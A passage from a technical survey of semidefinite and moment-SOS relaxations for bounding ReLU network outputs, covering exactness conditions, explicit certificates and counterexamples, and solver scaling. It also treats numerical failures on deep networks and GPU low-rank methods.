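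Exactness also depends on the objective. The interval v ∈ [−1, 4] has a positive midpoint, but the Shor relaxation allows x = 1 at v = 0, as the comparison with the triangle showed. Its upper bound on x − 0.8v is therefore at least 1, although the true maximum is 0.8.

### Several neurons at order 1

The 2025 paper covers two more cases, each for a whole layer. In one, the inputs form a box and the weight matrix is diagonal, so each neuron has its own input. The proof assumes that this matrix is the identity, which rescaling the inputs allows, and the relaxation then splits into one problem per neuron. Each problem is exact if its neuron meets the midpoint condition. The theorem omits that condition, but the interval [−5, 1] shows that it cannot simply be dropped.

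In the other case the inputs form a ball, and the weights can be arbitrary. The relaxation is not always exact here, although Azuma and colleagues conclude that it is, without any assumptions. With a single input a ball is an interval, and [−5, 1] is a counterexample. The relaxation can also be inexact when every midpoint is zero. One example has two inputs, forming a vector u in the unit disc, and six neurons without biases, whose weight vectors are w and −w for unit vectors w at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The outputs of each pair of neurons add up to |w·u|, and the sum of all six is at most 2. In the relaxation the two inputs can be perpendicular vectors of length 1/√2. Every |w·u| then becomes 1/√2, and the sum is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. Their proof wrongly treats certain multipliers as constants while changing the vectors they depend on.

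So the part of the 2025 paper that holds up covers layers that amount to separate neurons, with objectives in the outputs only.

### What order 2 adds for one neuron

At order 2, the bound x ≤ h needs no midpoint condition. An explicit certificate is

h − x = (1/h)(h − x)² + (1/h²)(h − x)²·x + (1/h²)x²·(h − v) − (1/h²)x·x(x − v).

If v depends on several inputs in a box, h − v is a nonnegative combination of the box constraints, so the certificate works for any number of inputs.

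For a neuron with a single input, order 2 is exact for every linear objective. The convex hull of the ReLU graph is then the triangle, and the only side that is not already a constraint is the chord. Write X = x/h and W = (x − v)/|ℓ|, so that the chord says X + W ≤ 1. Up to multiples of XW, which is zero on the network,

1 − X − W = (1 − X − W)² + (1 − X)²X + (1 − W)²W + X²(1 − X) + W²(1 − W).

On the network, X²(1 − X) = X²(h − v)/h and W²(1 − W) = W²(v − ℓ)/|ℓ|, so the last two terms count as squares times interval constraints.

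### Neurons that share inputs

The 2026 paper extends exactness at order 2 to some layers in which neurons do interact. Azuma and colleagues first remove the stable neurons, and those that are always on leave linear terms in the inputs. They then draw the input-sharing graph, whose nodes are the unstable neurons. An edge joins two neurons if some input has a nonzero weight in both. A diagonal weight matrix gives a graph without edges.

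Their theorem assumes that this graph is a matching, meaning that each unstable neuron shares inputs with at most one other. The layer then consists of single neurons and pairs, and no two of these blocks share an input, so the maximum of the objective is the sum of the blocks' maxima.

For a pair, the inputs fall into shared ones and private ones, which only one of the two neurons reads. The pair must be a regular rank-one edge, which involves two conditions:

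- The two neurons' weights on the shared inputs are proportional. All shared inputs then act through a single number t, which one can scale to lie in [−1, 1], and each neuron's input has the form vᵢ = pᵢ + αᵢt, where pᵢ depends only on its private inputs.
- Whatever value t takes, the private inputs can still make each vᵢ negative or positive.

The theorem also requires the objective to depend on the inputs only through p₁, p₂ and t. This condition can fail if, for example, an always-on neuron weights the shared inputs in a different proportion.

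### Two hulls joined by one number

The relaxation of a pair of neurons can be exact only if it captures the convex hull of the pair's graph, which is the set of points (t, v₁, v₂, x₁, x₂) that some input produces. Azuma and colleagues describe this hull in terms of the hulls of the two single neurons.

At t = −1, the convex hull of the first neuron's possible points (v₁, x₁) is a triangle with corners at the lowest input, the kink and the highest input. At t = 1 it is another such triangle. Both ends of the range of v₁ move linearly with t, so every point of the neuron's graph at an intermediate t is a mixture of a point in the triangle at −1 and a point in the triangle at 1, with weights (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. This step uses the second condition on the pair, which keeps the kink inside the range at every t. If the neuron became stable for some values of t, the triangles at t = ±1 would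 no longer determine the hull.

The weights depend only on t, so they are the same for both neurons. Once t is fixed, the neurons depend on different inputs and can take any combination of their values. One can therefore pair the two neurons' points at t = −1 and at t = 1, then mix the pairs using the shared weights. A point thus belongs to the hull of the pair exactly when (t, v₁, x₁) belongs to the hull of the first neuron and (t, v₂, x₂) to the hull of the second, with no further inequality linking the two neurons.

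This reduces a proof about two neurons to two single-neuron proofs. Farkas' lemma implies that any linear inequality that holds on the pair's hull is a sum of two inequalities, one in t, v₁ and x₁ and the other in t, v₂ and x₂. Azuma and colleagues use the claim that each such one-neuron inequality has an order-2 certificate. Adding the two certificates gives one for the pair, and adding the certificates of all blocks gives one for the layer. These additions don't raise the degree, so the order stays at 2.

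### The example in the paper

The appendix of the 2026 paper has four inputs in [−1, 1] and four neurons with inputs

v₁ = u₂ + ½u₁, v₂ = u₃ − ½u₁, v₃ = u₄, v₄ = u₂ + 2,

and the output y = x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ + x₄. The fourth neuron is always on because v₄ is at least 1, so x₄ = u₂ + 2. The other three are unstable. Neurons 1 and 2 share u₁, and neuron 3 stands alone, so the graph is a matching. The private inputs u₂ and u₃ range over [−1, 1] and the shared part only over [−½, ½], so the pair is a regular rank-one edge with t = u₁.

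Neuron 3 contributes −x₃, which is at most 0. For the pair, we maximize u₂ + x₁ + 2x₂. The best private inputs are u₂ = u₃ = 1, which leaves 4 − ½u₁, and this is largest at u₁ = −1. The pair's maximum is therefore 9/2, and adding the constant 2 from the fourth neuron gives γ* = 13/2.

Weaker relaxations do not give this value. The triangle relaxation gives 7. The Shor relaxation is much closer, but some choice of vectors for u₁, u₂ and u₃ in its vector picture attains 6.508, so order 1 is not exact.

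For order 2, Azuma and colleagues solved the semidefinite program numerically and obtained a certificate whose coefficients are off by at most 1.49 × 10⁻⁸. An exact certificate also exists. It splits the pair's maximum along u₁ into

9/2 − u₂ − x₁ − 2x₂ = [9/4 + ¾u₁ − u₂ − x₁] + [9/4 − ¾u₁ − 2x₂].

The second bracket needs nothing above degree 2:

9/4 − ¾u₁ − 2x₂ = (1/12)(3 + 2v₂ − 4x₂)² + (1/24)(u₁ + 4u₃ − 3)² + ⅛(1 − u₁²) + (1 − u₃²) − (4/3)x₂(x₂ − v₂).

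The first bracket needs degree 3:

9/4 + ¾u₁ − u₂ − x₁ = ⅛(1 + 2v₁ − 4x₁)² + ⅜(1 − u₂)² + (1 − u₂²) + ¼(1 + u₁)²(1 − u₂) + (1/16)(2 + u₁ − u₂)²(1 − u₁) + (1/16)(2 − u₁ − u₂)²(1 + u₁) − 2x₁(x₁ − v₁).

The paper describes the box with linear constraints, but this makes no difference here because 1 − u² = ½(1 + u)²(1 − u) + ½(1 − u)²(1 + u). Adding x₃ ≥ 0 for the third neuron completes the proof that y ≤ 13/2.

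The split uses a slope of ¾, but both brackets are nonnegative on the network for any slope between ½ and 1. This freedom to choose the slope makes the certificate possible.

### An objective for which no order is exact

If the objective for the same pair is instead x₁ + x₂, then at u₂ = u₃ = 1 the sum is (1 + ½u₁) + (1 − ½u₁) = 2 for every u₁. The maximum is 2, and a segment of inputs attains it. The only possible split is now to prove x₁ ≤ 1 + ½u₁ and x₂ ≤ 1 − ½u₁.

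All conditions of the 2026 theorem hold, but 2 − x₁ − x₂ has no certificate of any degree. Suppose it had one. The left side is zero along the segment, so any constraint that is strictly positive there, such as x₁ ≥ 0, must have a multiplier that vanishes on the segment. These multipliers are polynomials, so they vanish on the whole line through the segment, including the point u₁ = −2 outside the box. They are also sums of squares, so they are zero to first order near that point. Both x₁ and v₁ are zero at this point, so the equation x₁(x₁ − v₁) = 0 has no first-order part either. The only remaining term that contains x₁ to first order comes from x₁ − v₁ ≥ 0, which has a nonnegative multiplier. The coefficient of x₁ is therefore at least 0 on the right, but it is −1 on the left.

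The bound also stays above 2 at every order. Each of the four on/off patterns of the pair occurs on an open set of inputs, which guarantees that the search for certificates attains its optimum. If the bound were 2 at some order, there would therefore be a certificate of 2 at that order, and none exists.

The error is in the one-neuron claim. The inequality x₁ ≤ 1 + ½u₁ is true, but by the same argument it has no certificate of any degree. Azuma and colleagues take the one-neuron claim from their earlier work, and the 2025 preprint proves only the order-1 results above, for objectives in the outputs. The claim is correct for a neuron with one input, as the chord certificate shows, but fails for some objectives once there are two.

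The theorem therefore needs a condition that excludes such ties. The conditions for Marshall's theorem (no kink and no zero slope at a best input) exclude them and make some finite order exact. Order 2 suffices in the paper's own example, but whether it always suffices for matchings of this kind is open.

### How far this is from a trained layer

In a dense layer every neuron depends on every input, so all unstable neurons share inputs, and the graph is a matching only if at most two neurons are unstable. But two unstable neurons still fail the second condition on the pair, because neither has a private input that could change the sign of v₁ or v₂ once the shared inputs are fixed. A dense layer therefore qualifies only if it has at most one unstable neuron, and in that case two linear programs, one per branch, give the exact maximum.

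In the layers that do qualify, each block has at most two unstable neurons and hence at most four on/off patterns, so a few small linear programs per block compute γ* without any semidefinite program. The theorem is interesting because it shows how local certificates combine. Azuma and colleagues list as open the cases closer to practice: graphs in which a neuron has two or more neighbours, graphs with cycles, and pairs that depend on the shared inputs through two or more numbers. Their results also cover only networks with one hidden layer.

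### A reformulation that is exact for every network

Brown and colleagues instead start from a convex problem that has no gap for ReLU networks of any depth, and then relax it.

This formulation describes the network through nonnegative quantities: the output x of each neuron, its slack x − v, the positive and negative parts of each input, and the distances to the limits of the input region. Together with the constant 1, these form a vector s, and the unknown is again a matrix P that stands for ssᵀ. P must be completely positive, not only positive semidefinite, which means that it is a sum of matrices zzᵀ in which every vector z has only nonnegative entries.

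Each linear equation a·s = b of the network appears both in its original form and squared. These constraints fix the average of a·s at b and the average of its square at b², so the variance is zero and every piece z satisfies the equation, up to scaling. The ReLU equation requires the products x(x − v) to sum to zero over the pieces, and since none of them is negative, each is zero. Every piece is then a real state of the network, so the objective is an average of real outputs and cannot exceed the true maximum.

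The problem is convex, and all its constraints are linear except complete positivity. The difficulty now lies in that constraint, which no known efficient algorithm can test in general. Parrilo's hierarchy approximates the set of completely positive matrices from outside. It uses copositive matrices, which serve as certificates for the completely positive problem. A matrix M is copositive if sᵀMs ≥ 0 for all nonnegative s. Replacing each sᵢ by a square turns this condition into the nonnegativity of a polynomial of degree 4. Level r of the hierarchy requires that this polynomial, multiplied by the r-th power of the sum of squares of the variables, be a sum of squares.

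Level 0, which Brown and colleagues call 0-SOS, amounts to requiring that P be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. For matrices up to 4 × 4, this is equivalent to complete positivity. Larger matrices can meet this condition without being completely positive, because writing P as a sum of terms vvᵀ may require vectors v with negative entries even though P has none.

The nonnegative entries include the products of any two constraints, and these are worth a lot. For the objective x₁ + x₂, which defeats the hierarchy at every order, 0-SOS is exact. The certificate has degree 2:

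1 + ½u₁ − x₁ = ½(1 + u₁ + u₂ − 2x₁)² + ½(1 − u₂²) + (1 + u₁)(x₁ − v₁) − 2x₁(x₁ − v₁).

The third term is the product of a box constraint and a ReLU constraint. Replacing u₁ with −u₁ and u₂ with u₃ gives the corresponding result for the second neuron, which completes the proof that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

### Measured gaps of the first level

The 0-SOS relaxation was often exact on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. Brown and colleagues drew the weights and biases between −1 and 1, let both inputs range over [−1, 0.1] and computed the true minimum of the output with a mixed-integer solver. The 0-SOS bound was usually the tightest of those they compared. They plot its gaps without stating a typical value, but the median gaps of the three published relaxations they tested, including DeepSDP, were larger by orders of magnitude.

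Brown and colleagues also removed one group of constraints at a time. Without the requirement that P have no negative entries, the relative error ranged from 243 to about 51,000. Without the squared network equations, it ranged from 63 to 40,000. Bounds with errors this large are useless. Removing the linear input constraints loosened the bounds least, and some remained exact. None of the published SDPs they surveyed contains all of these constraints in full, but those SDPs did far better than the versions with a group removed because they add interval limits on the neurons, which partly make up for the missing constraints.

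Another network has two inputs, hidden layers of four, four and two neurons, and a minimum output of −2, attained at all four corners of the input box. The solver returned −2.0002, and Brown and colleagues factored the solution matrix into four nonnegative pieces, one for each corner. Zhang's definition of exactness would exclude this case because it requires a unique rank-one solution, although the bound is correct up to the solver's accuracy. Brown and colleagues suggest searching for such a factorization after solving 0-SOS, since finding one proves that the bound is exact.

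They tested no higher level. They write that higher levels scale poorly and that their use in verification needs further investigation. For the ten-neuron networks, the matrix at level 0 has 31 rows, and level 1 requires sums of squares of degree 6 in 31 variables. They point to Amir Ali Ahmadi and Anirudha Majumdar's variant of the hierarchy as a possible solution. It replaces positive semidefinite matrices with diagonally dominant ones, in which each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This turns each level into a linear program but loosens the bounds.

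## How large the matrices become, and what that costs

The order-2 relaxation is exact for some small layers, but for a trained network its semidefinite program can be too large to solve, because the number of moments grows with the fourth power of the number of variables.

### Counting rows and moments

A monomial of degree at most d in n variables can be represented by a row of d dots and n bars. The number of dots before the first bar is the exponent of the first variable, the number between the first two bars is the exponent of the second, and so on. Dots after the last bar are unused, so the degree can be less than d. Each monomial corresponds to exactly one choice of which d of the n + d positions hold dots, so there are C(n + d, d) monomials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

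The moment matrix of order d has one row for each monomial of degree at most d in the n variables, or C(n + d, d) rows. Its entries are moments of degree up to 2d, and C(n + 2d, 2d) of them are distinct. For the two-neuron network, n = 3 and d = 2 give 10 rows and 35 distinct moments. For large n, the order-2 matrix has about n²/2 rows and n⁴/24 distinct moments. At order 2, each linear or quadratic inequality adds a localizing matrix with only n + 1 rows, built from the same moments.

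### The dense matrix inside an interior-point solver

General-purpose solvers such as MOSEK use interior-point methods. They keep a moment matrix and a Gram matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, and improve both step by step. In each step, the solver computes how much to change every moment by solving a system of linear equations M·Δy = h, with one unknown per moment. Kočvara (2026), in *Failure Modes of Interior-Point SDP Solvers on Moment–SOS Hierarchies*, gives the entries of its matrix as

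Mᵢⱼ = ⟨Aᵢ, W Aⱼ W⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds the results. Aᵢ has a 1 wherever moment i appears in the moment matrix and a 0 elsewhere. The solver computes W from the current moment and Gram matrices. Although Aᵢ is almost empty, W generally has no zeros, so every entry of M adds up products of nonzero numbers and M is dense.

With m moments, M has m² entries and takes 8m² bytes in double precision, or half as much if the solver uses its symmetry. Solving the system takes about m³/3 operations, while filling in M takes only about N⁴, where N is the side of the moment matrix. Since m grows like n²ᵈ, the time per step grows like n⁶ᵈ, or n¹² at order 2. Hou, Tang and Toh (2025) give the same n⁶ᵈ rate in *A Low-rank Augmented Lagrangian Method for Polyhedral–SDP and Moment-SOS Relaxations*.

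The times in this table assume 10¹² operations per second, roughly what a fast workstation processor achieves.

| Variables in one moment matrix | Order | Side | Moments | Memory for M | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (two layers of 8) | 2 | 153 | 4,845 | 0.19 GB | 0.04 seconds |
| 16 (two layers of 8) | 3 | 969 | 74,613 | 45 GB | 2 minutes |
| 40 (two layers of 20) | 2 | 861 | 135,751 | 147 GB | 14 minutes |
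| 100 (two layers of 50) | 2 | 5,151 | 4.6 million | 170 TB | 1 year |
| 785 (784 inputs, one neuron) | 2 | 309,291 | 16 billion | 2 billion TB | – |
| 1,284 (784 inputs, 500 neurons) | 2 | 826,255 | 114 billion | 100 billion TB | – |

Interior-point solvers usually need a few dozen steps, so bounding a network with two layers of 20 neurons takes several hours. At order 2, a laptop with 8 GB of memory, like the one Chen and colleagues used, can hold M for at most 27 variables. A server with 1 TB can hold it for up to 51, enough for two layers of 25 neurons. The actual limits are lower because the solver has to store other data too.

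Order 1 avoids this problem because a solver can also take the entries of the moment matrix as unknowns, which gives a linear system with one equation per constraint instead of one per moment. At order 1 every moment has its own entry, so the only constraints are the network's own and the condition that the corner entry is 1. A network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons has 2,285 constraints in total: 500 ReLU equations, 1,000 linear inequalities, 784 box constraints and the corner condition. The linear system's dense matrix takes 42 MB.

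From order 2 on, the same moment appears in several entries of the moment matrix, so if each entry is a separate unknown, extra equations must keep the repeated entries equal. At order 2 there are about n⁴/12 of these equations, twice the number of moments, so the form with one unknown per moment takes less computation. Kočvara converts each problem to this form before passing it to Loraine, a solver that runs efficiently only on problems in this form.

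### Width sets the limit

When the relaxation is split into cliques, the entry of M for two moments is zero unless some clique contains both. If each clique covers two neighbouring layers, M becomes a chain of dense blocks, each overlapping the next only in the moments of the layer they share. A solver that exploits this pattern can eliminate the blocks one after another without creating new nonzero entries, so memory and time add up over the cliques.

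For a network with ten layers of 8 neurons each, counting the input as a layer, the unsplit relaxation of order 2 has 80 variables and 1.9 million moments, and M would take 30 TB of memory. The split relaxation has nine cliques of 16 variables, and its nine blocks take 1.7 GB. With twenty layers, the blocks would take about twice as much. Doubling the width instead multiplies memory by up to 256 and time by up to 4,096, because the number of moments grows with the fourth power of the width.

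Balada Gaggioli and colleagues derive the same behaviour for their chains of states. The size of the program grows linearly with the length of the chain but combinatorially with the number of values in a state. In their scalability test with two values per state, the largest matrix in the chordal hierarchy stayed 56 × 56 as the number of variables rose from 10 to 1,000, and each additional variable added exactly 141 linear constraints.

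The width of the input layer matters as much as that of the hidden layers. Splitting the last hidden layer of the 784–500 network neuron by neuron gives 500 cliques of 785 variables, each containing one neuron and all inputs, but only reduces the side of the largest matrix from 826,255 to 309,291. A single matrix of that size takes 765 GB, not counting M. With 1,000 inputs, the same kind of clique gives a side of 502,503, and Chen and colleagues write that the split relaxation of order 2 "cannot be implemented in practice".

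### What the ReLU equations save

Deleting the rows and columns that the ReLU equations make redundant shrank the two-neuron network's matrix from 10×10 to 8×8. The solver can also replace every moment that contains x² with moments that do not. Both steps save much less for larger networks.

A clique of two hidden layers contains the equations of only the later layer, because those of the earlier layer involve the layer before it. Suppose the clique has n variables, of which n/2 are neurons with an equation. At order 2, each such neuron removes one row and the C(n + 2, 2) moments that are divisible by its square. Moments divisible by two squares would count twice, so one adds them back once. For n = 16 this leaves

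4,845 − 8 · 153 + 28 = 3,649 moments.

| Variables | Moments before | Moments after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,845 | 3,649 | 0.19 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 40 | 135,751 | 118,721 | 147 GB | 113 GB |
| 100 | 4,598,126 | 4,341,801 | 170 TB | 151 TB |

The share of moments eliminated is roughly 6/n, so it shrinks as the layers get wider. In a clique of one neuron and 784 inputs, the equation removes one of 309,291 rows.

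### Deep networks and the missing interior

Interior-point methods need a strictly feasible matrix, meaning one that satisfies the constraints and has only positive eigenvalues. Without one, solvers can stall or return wrong values. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that, at order 1, the lack of such a matrix becomes a serious problem as networks get deeper, even if each layer is narrow.

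Another semidefinite program measured the interior directly by finding the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue among all feasible matrices. The networks had 2 to 16 layers of 20 neurons and classified images of handwritten digits or clothing, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels. Each combination of depth and dataset had 50 problems. The solver used 512-bit arithmetic, eight times the length of standard double-precision numbers.

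For the digits, the average smallest eigenvalue fell from 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ with four, 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ with six and 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. The solver finished only 18% of the problems with ten layers and none with 16. The average with ten layers was −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The true value can't be negative, because the matrix of any real network state is feasible, so this is a numerical error around zero.

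The moments of inputs drawn at random from the box form a feasible matrix with positive eigenvalues, unless some nontrivial linear combination of the constant, the inputs and the neurons is zero on the whole box. If no such combination exists and every neuron switches between active and inactive on the box, the order-1 relaxation therefore has an interior at any depth, though that interior can be too small for a solver to use.

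Ueda and colleagues offer two theoretical causes, but neither fully explains the effect of depth. The first is a neuron that is always off. If its upper limit in the relaxation is zero, its diagonal entry must also be zero, so the relaxation has no interior. But they remove these neurons beforehand, and any always-off neuron they fail to detect has a positive upper limit, so the argument doesn't apply. The second is a neuron with very small weights and bias, which forces a small eigenvalue. The bound they prove for this case contains a factor that usually grows with depth, so it doesn't imply that deeper networks have smaller eigenvalues.

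They also removed constraints to see which ones matter. Without the ReLU equations, the average smallest eigenvalue still fell from 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ with sixteen. With the interval limits applied only to the inputs, the eigenvalue was larger at eight and ten layers than with all constraints, but it was also zero, up to numerical error, at twelve.

### Five remedies

Ueda and colleagues then tried five changes to the relaxation:

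- **Tolerance:** let the average of x(x − v) lie between −0.01 and 0.01 instead of requiring zero.
- **Leaky ReLU:** replace the ReLU graph by a slightly larger region, bounded by a function with slope 0.01 for negative inputs.
- **Matrix scaling:** rescale the rows and columns of the matrix by the neurons' upper limits.
- **Weight scaling:** rescale each layer's weights so that no neuron has very small ones, and undo this in the last layer.
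- **No hidden limits:** drop the interval limits on the hidden neurons.

They tested these on digit images at full size, with a double-precision solver and 50 problems per depth. They counted a problem as solved if the two optima differed by less than 10⁻⁶. The comparison included the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues and LayerSDP, a version of it that splits the matrix along the layers and adds the triangle relaxation's constraints. Every method solved at least 98% of the problems on networks with up to six layers.

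| Method | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| LayerSDP | 82% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaky ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Matrix scaling | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Weight scaling | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Tolerance | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| No hidden limits | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |

Scaling the weights hardly helped, which suggests that small weights were not the main cause. Dropping the hidden limits worked best. Ueda and colleagues report that it loosened the bounds only slightly, much less than the tolerance did, and they conclude that the limits do more harm than good.

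This conflicts with the experience of Raghunathan and colleagues, whose certificates were worthless without the limits on hidden neurons. The comparison by Ueda and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only problems that every method solved, and LayerSDP solved just 2% at ten layers. It therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the remedy gives useful bounds for the deep networks it is meant for.

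They also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification research, with 100 neurons per layer. The smallest eigenvalue was negative for the nine-layer network and for one two-layer network. For the remaining two networks, which also have two layers, it was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, both larger than the 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ of the two-layer networks that caused no trouble. These four tests used double precision, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

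### Strict feasibility at order 2

At order 2, the ReLU equations leave the feasible set without an interior, even for a single neuron. Hou and colleagues show that all equations of degree at most the order can be written together as AX = 0, where X is the moment matrix and A has known entries. Every feasible X then has the form UᵀΘU, where U is known and Θ is a smaller positive semidefinite matrix. Replacing X with Θ is called facial reduction. It generally requires solving further semidefinite programs, which is why Ueda and colleagues did not pursue it. For the ReLU equations at order 2, however, A has one row per neuron, and the reduction only requires deleting the row and column for x². At order 3, A has n + 1 rows per neuron.

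Deleting these rows may not be enough to give the relaxation an interior. In the two-neuron network, x₂(x₁ − u) is zero for every input, because the second neuron is on only when the first is. The reduced 8 × 8 matrix of any real distribution therefore has a zero eigenvalue, and the relaxation has an interior only if it allows pseudo-moments that break this relation. As the order rises, these pseudo-moments approach the moments of real distributions and the interior shrinks to nothing, so raising the order to improve the bound can make the problem harder to solve numerically.

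### When double precision is not enough

Kočvara shows how severe this can be on three problems with one or two variables. In each, the true minimum is 0 and no finite order is exact. One minimizes x₁ subject to x₁³ ≥ x₂² inside the unit disc. Like a ReLU network at its kink, it has a constraint whose gradient vanishes at a critical point. Kočvara compared double-precision solvers with Loraine in extended precision, and Loraine's results match a conjectured formula in every digit shown.

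| Order | Extended precision | CSDP (double precision) | MOSEK (double precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0667 | −0.0667 | −0.0667 |
| 4 | −0.0286 | −0.0286 | −0.0286 |
| 6 | −0.0101 | −0.0171 | −0.0131 |
| 15 | −0.0013 | −0.0171 | −0.0124 |

From order 7 on, the double-precision bounds stop improving. In the other two problems, the computed bounds form a smooth curve that converges at the wrong rate, and some solvers report an optimal solution even though the value is wrong. Most of the wrong values are looser than the correct ones, so they are still valid bounds. But at order 30 of one problem, the primal value from CSDP is +1.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is not a valid lower bound because the true minimum is 0.

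At orders 2 and 3, the only ones feasible for networks of more than a few neurons, the solvers' results agree to about five digits on these problems. This is reassuring, though the problems have far fewer variables than a network. Extended precision is a safeguard, but the arithmetic Kočvara used stores four double-precision numbers for each entry, so M takes four times as much memory as in double precision.

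### Solvers without the dense matrix

Two families of methods avoid M. First-order methods such as ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers) alternate between satisfying the linear constraints and projecting the matrix onto the set of positive semidefinite matrices, which means computing all its eigenvalues and setting the negative ones to zero. Low-rank methods write the moment matrix as X = RRᵀ, where R has N rows but only a few columns, and optimize R. They suit exact relaxations with a single optimal point, because the moment matrix then has rank one.

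Low-rank solvers on graphics processors (GPUs) can handle matrices with millions of rows. *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (2024) introduces *cuLoRADS*, which solves Max-Cut problems (splitting a graph in two to cut as many edges as possible) with matrices of side 10 million in 10 seconds to a minute on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. Earlier solvers needed at least dozens of hours. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports that *cuLoRADS* has since reached a side of 170 million on certain problems. In *cuHALLaR*, Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues (2025) report solving problems on graphs with 8.4 million vertices, with speedups of up to 135 times on such problems.

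These sizes don't carry over to order 2. The Max-Cut relaxation has one constraint per row, which sets the diagonal entry to 1. An order-2 moment matrix also needs constraints that make all copies of the same moment equal. *Solving Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs via Manifold Optimization* (2023) presents ManiSDP, a solver that handles order-2 relaxations of quadratic problems with up to 120 variables that equal 1 or −1. At 120 variables, the matrix has side 7,261 and there are 17,869,161 constraints, about 2,500 per row. An interior-point solver with one unknown per moment would need 578 TB to store M.

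Hou and colleagues designed their solver, RiNNAL-POP, for this kind of problem. It averages the copies of a moment to make them equal, which takes little computation. It also builds the equations AX = 0 into R, which avoids the difficulties caused by the missing interior. Since optimizing R can get stuck at a point that is not optimal, the solver regularly takes a step on the full matrix, which also adjusts the number of columns in R. Hou and colleagues extended the method to moment relaxations with localizing matrices, which ReLU inequalities require.

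The closest precedent for chains is a robotics paper, *Fast and Certifiable Trajectory Optimization* (2024). It plans movements such as landing a vehicle or backing a car into a space, where each time step interacts only with its neighbours, much like the layers of a network. The order-1 relaxation is very loose for these problems, so the method solves the split order-2 relaxation with cuADMM, a GPU version of ADMM. According to the paper, ADMM has an empirical advantage on degenerate problems from higher-order relaxations. Ueda and colleagues instead expect first-order methods such as ADMM to be hurt more when the interior is missing, but they did not run one.

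By size alone, two layers of 50 neurons should be within reach of these methods. The moment matrix has side 5,151 and takes 212 MB. There are 8.7 million equations setting copies of the same moment equal, about half as many as ManiSDP handled. One projection takes roughly a second at 10¹² operations per second, but this estimate does not cover how many steps a ReLU problem would need. First-order methods are far too slow for the 784–500 network, because projecting one of its 500 clique matrices once would take about three days.

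First-order methods also stop at lower accuracy, so a rigorous bound has to include a larger correction. If all variables are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, every monomial is at most 1 in absolute value. If the returned Gram matrix then has a smallest eigenvalue of −δ instead of zero, the supposed sum of squares can fall below zero by at most δ times the side of the matrix. Any mismatch between the coefficients adds to this correction. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and two layers of 20 neurons, the correction is below 0.001. For the 784–500 network it would be up to 0.31 for each of the 500 cliques, or about 155 in total, which would make the bound useless.

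## Experiments on the range of a network's outputs

Memory limits order 2 to networks with narrow layers. The main experiment on output ranges, in Matthew Newton and Antonis Papachristodoulou's *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, stays within that limit, using two to eight neurons per layer for most of the order-2 tests. The preprint dates from February 2022, and *Automatica* published a revised version in August 2023 with different test networks and more competing methods.

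### A polytope, one face at a time

A network with two outputs maps its input box to a region of the plane. Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose this region in a polytope. For each of several directions c chosen in advance, they look for the smallest γ for which they can prove that the output y satisfies cᵀy ≤ γ. Each direction gives one face of the polytope and requires solving one semidefinite program. If the polytope lies inside the safe region, the network is safe. If linear inequalities describe the safe region, only their directions are needed, as Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026) note for the same construction in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*.

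Even with perfect bounds, the polytope usually contains points the network can't output, because it is convex and the output region usually isn't. Take the outputs x₁ = ReLU(u) and x₂ = ReLU(u − ½). As u runs from −1 to 1, the output stays at (0, 0), moves to (½, 0) and then to (1, ½). The smallest polytope containing this path is the triangle with those three corners. It includes (½, ¼), which no input produces, and raising the hierarchy's order can't remove this point.

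To prove a face, one has to show that no point satisfying the network's constraints has cᵀy > γ. Stengle's Positivstellensatz states that a set defined by polynomial constraints is empty exactly when some combination of the constraints, which may include products of inequalities, equals −1. The preprint writes out these products but omits them from its test, which therefore reduces to searching for a certificate of Lasserre's hierarchy with cᵀy as the objective. Including the products could have helped, since two of them solve the two-neuron example without going to order 2.

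### Constraints for three activation functions

The test applies to any activation function that polynomial inequalities can describe. For ReLU, Newton and Papachristodoulou use the three exact conditions plus interval limits on each neuron's output. Raising the order therefore brings the bounds towards the network's true maximum.

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are not piecewise polynomial, so no finite list of polynomial constraints describes their graphs exactly. Newton and Papachristodoulou enclose each graph between straight lines instead. The simplest enclosure for the sigmoid is the sector constraint

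(x − ½)(¼v + ½ − x) ≥ 0,

which keeps the output x between ½ and the line ¼v + ½. This is loose, so they use two sectors. The right one starts from a point on the curve with positive input and draws two lines through it. One line touches the curve further to the left, and the other passes through the curve's right end. On both sides of the point, the curve runs between the two lines. The left sector is the mirror image.

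Suppose v ranges over [−4, 4] and the two points are at v = 1 and v = −1. At v = 2 the sigmoid equals 0.881. The single sector, together with the interval limits, allows values from 0.5 to 0.982, while the two sectors allow values from 0.815 to 0.967.

That remaining width limits how tight the bounds can get. For the objective x − 0.05v, the sigmoid's true maximum is 0.803. The point v = 2.065, x = 0.982 satisfies both sectors and the interval limits, and its value is 0.879. Every order of the hierarchy allows this point, so the bounds can never fall below 0.879. They are valid for the sigmoid, but raising the order only brings them closer to the maximum of the problem with sectors.

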